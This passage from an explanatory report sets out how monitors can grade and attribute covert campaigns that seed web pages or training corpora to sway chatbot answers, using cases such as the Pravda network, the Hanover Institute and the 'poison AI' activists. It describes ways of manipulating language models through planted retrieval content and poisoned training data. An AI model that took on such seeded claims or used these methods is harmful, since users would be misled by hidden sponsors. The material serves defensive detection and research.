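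GDI has tried something like the last condition. When it blocked 191 sites for Claude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim differed by only three, too few to show whether the block affected agreement.

Even if a model repeats the claim with web access off, it may not have learned it from the campaign, because other publishers may have repeated the claim before the training cutoff. The researcher can narrow this down by asking for details found only in the campaign's version, such as a wrong date or a misspelled name. A developer can also train two small models on the same corpus, one with the campaign's pages and one without, and ask both the same questions. If only the first repeats the claim, the pages are the likely cause, though a larger commercial model might respond differently.

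## Deciding whether the evidence shows a covert campaign

A model can absorb a text that nobody planted, and a campaign can plant texts that no model absorbs. Tests on models therefore can't settle whether a covert campaign exists. To decide that, a monitor can take these steps:

1. Write down the exact finding, such as "one operator runs these 40 sites", and what evidence would refute it.
2. Grade coordination, concealment and the aim of reaching AI systems separately.
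3. Check the innocent explanations against comparable accounts or sites.
4. Estimate how many of the flagged accounts or sites are false alarms.
5. Name a sponsor only if documents, money or infrastructure connect it to the content.
6. Ask everyone named for a response, then publish the finding with its confidence level and gaps.

### Three separate grades

| | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence |
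|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Similar texts or posting times | Similarity well above that of a matched comparison group, and again in new data | A shared brief, shared instructions or a common operator account |
| Concealment | No named author or owner | A false identity, or paid posts without a label | Instructions to hide the sponsor, or a provably false statement about it |
| Aim of reaching AI systems | Features that also help with search engines, such as question headings | Several features of no use to human readers, or a contractor that sells influence over chatbots | A contract, brief or public statement that names the aim |

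A monitor shouldn't average the grades, because strong evidence of coordination can't make up for weak evidence of the aim. The grade for the aim should specify whether the campaign targets training or retrieval. For the Pravda network, there is strong evidence of coordination but only moderate evidence of the aim, because the American Sunlight Project inferred the aim largely from how badly the sites serve human readers.

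### Rival explanations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that thirteen states had deliberately coordinated their operations on Twitter. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested this claim by comparing the states' accounts with ordinary users who had discussed similar topics at the same time. Accounts linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, for example, had seemed suspiciously close to Qatar's, but their retweets differed from those of ordinary users by an amount that would arise by chance about half the time. In 197 tests, no pair of states stood out significantly. These results leave little reason to claim that the states cooperated, though they don't rule it out, especially as control data existed for only some operations.

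Before naming anyone, a monitor should check at least these explanations:

- The accounts reacted to the same news.
- The texts come from one public source, such as a press release.
- One language model wrote the texts for unconnected users. Their shared phrases should then also appear in AI-written text on other subjects.
- The owner wants advertising income or search traffic.
- The sites share a contractor but not a client. The contractor's other sites should then have the same features.
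- People found the message convincing and repeat it sincerely.
- The detector flags one political side more than the other, as some did in the tests by Antonakaki and Ioannidis.

A dense cluster of similar accounts doesn't rule out these explanations. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched for dense clusters in data on 26 known operations, using four null models, which are assumptions about how accounts behave without coordination. Each data set covered one operation and one type of action, such as sharing links. Under one null model, theory predicted that the operation would be undetectable in 51 data sets. The search still found a significantly dense cluster in 46 of them, but it identified the operation's accounts better than chance in only 18.

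The share of data sets in which detection should be easy ranged from 36% to 84%, depending on the null model, so a monitor should report its results under more than one. The crudest null models were best at identifying known operations, perhaps because platforms mostly catch operations that make little effort to hide. Accuracy on known operations may therefore overstate how well a detector finds those that platforms have missed.

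### How many flagged accounts belong to the campaign

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 500 of them in a campaign, and a detector finds 90% of those 500. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to work out what share of flagged accounts are real targets:

share = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

Here π is the campaign's share of all accounts (0.0005), s is the share of campaign accounts that the detector flags (0.9), and q is the share of other accounts that it flags (the false-positive rate).

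| False-positive rate | Campaign accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that belong to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | 100 | 82% |

So a detector that clears 99% of innocent accounts is wrong about 96% of the accounts it flags. Even the last row overstates performance, because a detector with a stricter threshold usually also misses more campaign accounts.

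In practice, nobody knows the size of the campaign beforehand. The 82% would fall to 31% if the campaign had 50 accounts and rise to 98% if it had 5,000. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, criticise researchers who use a bot detector to measure how common bots are. The reasoning is circular because choosing the detector's threshold already requires an assumption about how common bots are. A monitor should instead calculate the result for a range of plausible campaign sizes.

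Published error rates also need careful reading. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) reports a 10.8% false-positive rate for a detector of election rumours, tested on 250 posts the detector had labelled as rumours and 250 it had not. Rumours made up only 0.66% of all posts. If the detector had wrongly flagged 10.8% of ordinary posts, it would have labelled more than a tenth of the data as rumours. The figure is therefore more likely the share of flagged posts that were not rumours, which would be 27 of the 250.

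### Adding a second signal

Suppose the detector with the 1% false-positive rate uses shared links, and a second, equally accurate detector uses posting times. If their errors are independent, the accounts flagged by both will include 405 from the campaign and about 100 others. Counting only those accounts raises the campaign's share of flagged accounts from 4% to 80%.

But breaking news leads innocent people to post the same link and to post at the same time. If the second detector also flags 30% of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged, about 3,000 of them remain, and the campaign's share of flagged accounts rises only to 12%. The monitor can measure this overlap on ordinary accounts. If the detectors' errors were independent, both would flag about one ordinary account in 10,000, but in this example both flag 30 in 10,000.

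Iannucci and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice. Combining M independent signals of equal strength should lower the strength needed for detection by a factor of √M, or about 2.6 for their seven types of action. The real gain was smaller, partly because pairs of accounts shared only 1.34 types of action on average and different members of an operation took part in different types. When the researchers pooled all seven types, most of the accounts their method flagged were ordinary. The median share belonging to the operation was 4% to 22%, depending on the null model.

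Two similarity scores from the same set of posts are usually weaker evidence of a covert campaign than one score and a contract, because a news event could raise both scores but couldn't produce a contract.

### Borderline cases

| Case | Coordination | Concealment | Aim of reaching AI systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about friendly AI | Strong | None at the source | Strong, for training | Open seeding |
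| Sentient Futures' corpus | Strong | None at the source | Strong, for training | Open seeding |
| A company's own pages for chatbots | One publisher | None | Often strong, mainly for retrieval | Marketing |
| Volunteers who share a cause | Varies | None if the appeal is public | Varies | Covert only if an organiser hides its role |
| Hanover Institute | Strong | Moderate | Moderate for retrieval, weak for training | Partly disclosed government campaign |

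In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook asked for about $5,000 on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. He guessed that training data contains 700 million words of fiction about AI that misbehaves and 300 million about AI that behaves well, and that $7,000 would pay for enough machine-written books to double the 300 million. The project received a grant and published 5,000 novels about a friendly AI in a zip file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Ordinary web crawlers don't usually unpack such files, so the project is closer to offering developers a dataset than to flooding the internet.

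A follow-up, *Special Persona Training*, describes 40,000 more stories about benevolent angelic beings. A model trained on them and told that it was one of these beings showed mildly positive results. Blunt, repetitive statements seemed to work better than stories, which made the author more pessimistic about fiction as a method. General fiction about friendly AI also helped little in the alignment pretraining experiment.

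Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and possible digital minds, runs a similar project with a partner, CaML. Anyone can enter a prompt on its website, which then generates an essay or story about AI that protects non-human beings. The organisers offer $5,000 in prizes and plan to give the collected texts to AI companies. Their software varies the texts' style and removes common signs of AI writing. That would be suspicious on an anonymous website, but the organisers publicly explain the process and its purpose, so it isn't evidence of concealment here.

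Ordinary generative engine optimization isn't covert, but its content can still be false. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got chatbots to present him as a champion hot dog eater among journalists. His demonstration showed how easily one person can mislead a chatbot without a hidden network. Generative engine optimization becomes covert when a company pays people to recommend it under the names of apparently independent customers.

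A monitor is most likely to wrongly accuse volunteers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make AI models useless by corrupting their data. Their aim is clearly about AI, but people can share it without taking instructions from anyone. If an organiser publicly appeals to volunteers, their similar posts are evidence of open coordination. Secret instructions or undisclosed payments would change the grade for concealment.

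### When a text loses its label

People who think openness at the source is enough can argue that a publisher controls only its own pages. Others may copy a text without its label, and a chatbot may summarise it without naming the sponsor, but the same happens to encyclopedias and scientific papers. A public statement also lets developers find the texts and exclude them. If a lost label made a campaign covert, an honest publisher could be judged to have run a covert campaign because of what other people did.

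The best opposing argument is that a disclosure doesn't inform readers who never see it. A sponsor who expects software to drop the page footer can put the disclosure there and still benefit from appearing independent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659*, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover Institute content when tested with neutral questions.

It seems fairest to judge a publisher by what it did and what it could easily have foreseen, and to record separately any later loss of labels. A developer may still reasonably exclude or label openly seeded text, because the developer's users can't see who wrote it. A sponsor that knows chatbots are its audience should name itself in the first sentence, which takes little effort.

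The grade for concealment can be hard to settle even when a site has a sponsor notice in its footer, as the Hanover Institute's does. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that the institute later added a funding page. There, the institute admits that an earlier version denied external funding, but says the denial was true at the time. A copy of the denial dated 7 August or later would raise the grade to strong, because by then a filed report had already named Israel's advertising agency as the client.

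The Guardian also found that the site's first llms.txt file was the standard file of Res, a platform that helps businesses get cited by chatbots. Res's founder had registered as a subcontractor on Piro's Israeli account. This strengthens the evidence that Piro wanted to influence chatbot answers, although the filing's stated goal, according to Gizmodo, was to "educate the U.S. public".

### Naming a sponsor

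Similar text can show that two sites have a common source, but not who paid for them. Supporters, imitators and rivals can all copy a government's message. To name a sponsor, a monitor also needs evidence of a contract, a payment, or infrastructure that the sponsor or its contractor controls.

Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, sort evidence into three categories:

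- technical evidence, such as domain records and payments
- behavioural evidence, such as how accounts spread a message
- contextual evidence, such as timing, content and who benefits

One recommendation is to require independent indicators from at least two categories. This is a useful minimum, but behavioural and contextual evidence alone would meet it, and both may also be consistent with the activity of a government's sincere supporters.

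Smith and colleagues' main example is a campaign that accused Ukrainian leaders of corruption. Monitoring software identified 462 Russian-affiliated sources and 223 bots, and the posts followed Russian state messaging. They conclude with high confidence that the operation was between "state-shaped" (the state gives some support, such as informal coordination) and "state-coordinated" (the state coordinates outside groups and helps them). They acknowledge having no payment records or contracts. The evidence supports "state-shaped" well, but "state-coordinated" is less certain because proof of it usually lies in records that outsiders can't see.

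A monitor should name only the part of the chain it can document, which may be a country, a company, or a company working for a government. Most platform takedowns name proxies rather than governments, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) left 65% of 540 incidents unattributed, although they showed signs of links to Russian or Chinese infrastructure. Whether a state is legally responsible is a further question, as Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) points out.

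Even a well-documented chain can have gaps. Havas, the intermediary for Piro and Clock Tower X, paid American firms $24.9 million, but The Guardian found no published Israeli contract with Havas for that period. The American filings still identify the client, so the missing contract mainly leaves the terms and total budget unclear.

### Publishing the finding

A monitor should define terms such as "high confidence" with numbers. In a comparison of scales by Smith and colleagues, "high" means 60–79% on two scales, but the corruption case uses it for 80% or more. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) also uses a scale from low to high confidence. A monitor should publish its scale and give a separate range for each major claim, since it may be almost certain of the sponsor but unsure of the aim. It should also explain how it chose its cases. EUvsDisinfo, for example, describes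 the data in the EU report as a selective sample from a limited period.

Before publishing, the monitor should send each person or company the specific allegations about them and give them enough time to reply. The Guardian contacted Piro, Havas and the Israeli agency. When neither Piro nor Israel's foreign ministry replied, it printed their earlier statements. The Guardian had archived the llms.txt file on 13 August, a day before the first press report on the institute, and someone later replaced the file.

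Defamation law is another reason for precise wording. In England, a publisher that relies on truth as a defence has to prove it, though the law also protects reasonable publication in the public interest. In the United States, public figures must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while private individuals generally must show at least negligence. "These 40 accounts posted the same paragraph" is much easier to defend than "these 40 people are paid agents". A 2024 EU directive helps defendants get clearly unfounded cross-border suits dismissed early, but Smith and colleagues expect more litigation from organisations connected to Russia's influence operations.

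If a finding turns out to be wrong, the monitor should correct the original page and keep a dated record of the change. It should also tell every platform and developer that received its list of domains, because a site can stay on a blocklist long after a published correction.

Publicizing a campaign can spread the claims that a monitor wants to expose. Smith and colleagues note that a response may draw attention to an operation few people had noticed. With corpus seeding, crawlers can also collect the monitor's own report. A report should therefore put the accurate information first, paraphrase the false claim once and avoid links to the live site. The monitor can share full lists of claims and phrases with platforms, developers and other researchers under controlled access.

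Staying silent about a campaign also has drawbacks. After journalists exposed the Hanover Institute, The Guardian found that ChatGPT still linked to the institute's reports but warned of controversy over its funding. The coverage had filled a data void about the institute itself. It therefore usually makes sense to publicise who is behind a site while repeating as little as possible of its claims.

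### An audit record

The record below applies the procedure to the Hanover Institute.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Piro distributes the site for Israel's government advertising agency and meant chatbots to use it |
| Material | 124 reports, published 6–14 August 2026 |
| Stored copies | The Guardian's copy of the llms.txt file, 13 August; the Justice Department's copy of Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), received 7 August at 6:13 p.m.; a fingerprint of each file |
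| Method | Search terms, code version and dates; here, a count of question headlines (123 of 124) and a search of the foreign-agent register |
| Coordination | Strong: the filings and page notices identify one distributor |
| Concealment | Moderate: sponsor named in the footer, but an institute with no known legal existence |
| Aim | Moderate for retrieval: the Res file and Piro's advertising; weak for training |
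| Sponsor | Strong: the filings name the agency, Havas and Piro |
| Rival explanations | Advocacy for human readers explains the reports, but not the Res file |
| Expected false alarms | Not applicable, because no statistical detector selected the site |
| Gaps | No known contract that mentions AI for this site; no current Israeli contract with Havas; no evidence that a model trained on the reports |
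| Confidence | Sponsor 95–99%; aim of influencing chatbot answers 80–95%; aim of entering training data 30–60% |
| Responses | Piro describes its work as putting accurate, sourced facts on the record; Israel's foreign ministry denies conducting influence operations in the United States |
| Changes | Version number, date, reason and who received the correction |

The percentages are judgements, since no formula combines such different kinds of evidence. A second team should therefore use the stored copies and the method to assign its own grades before seeing the first team's. If the teams disagree, the published record should show both grades and the reasons for them.
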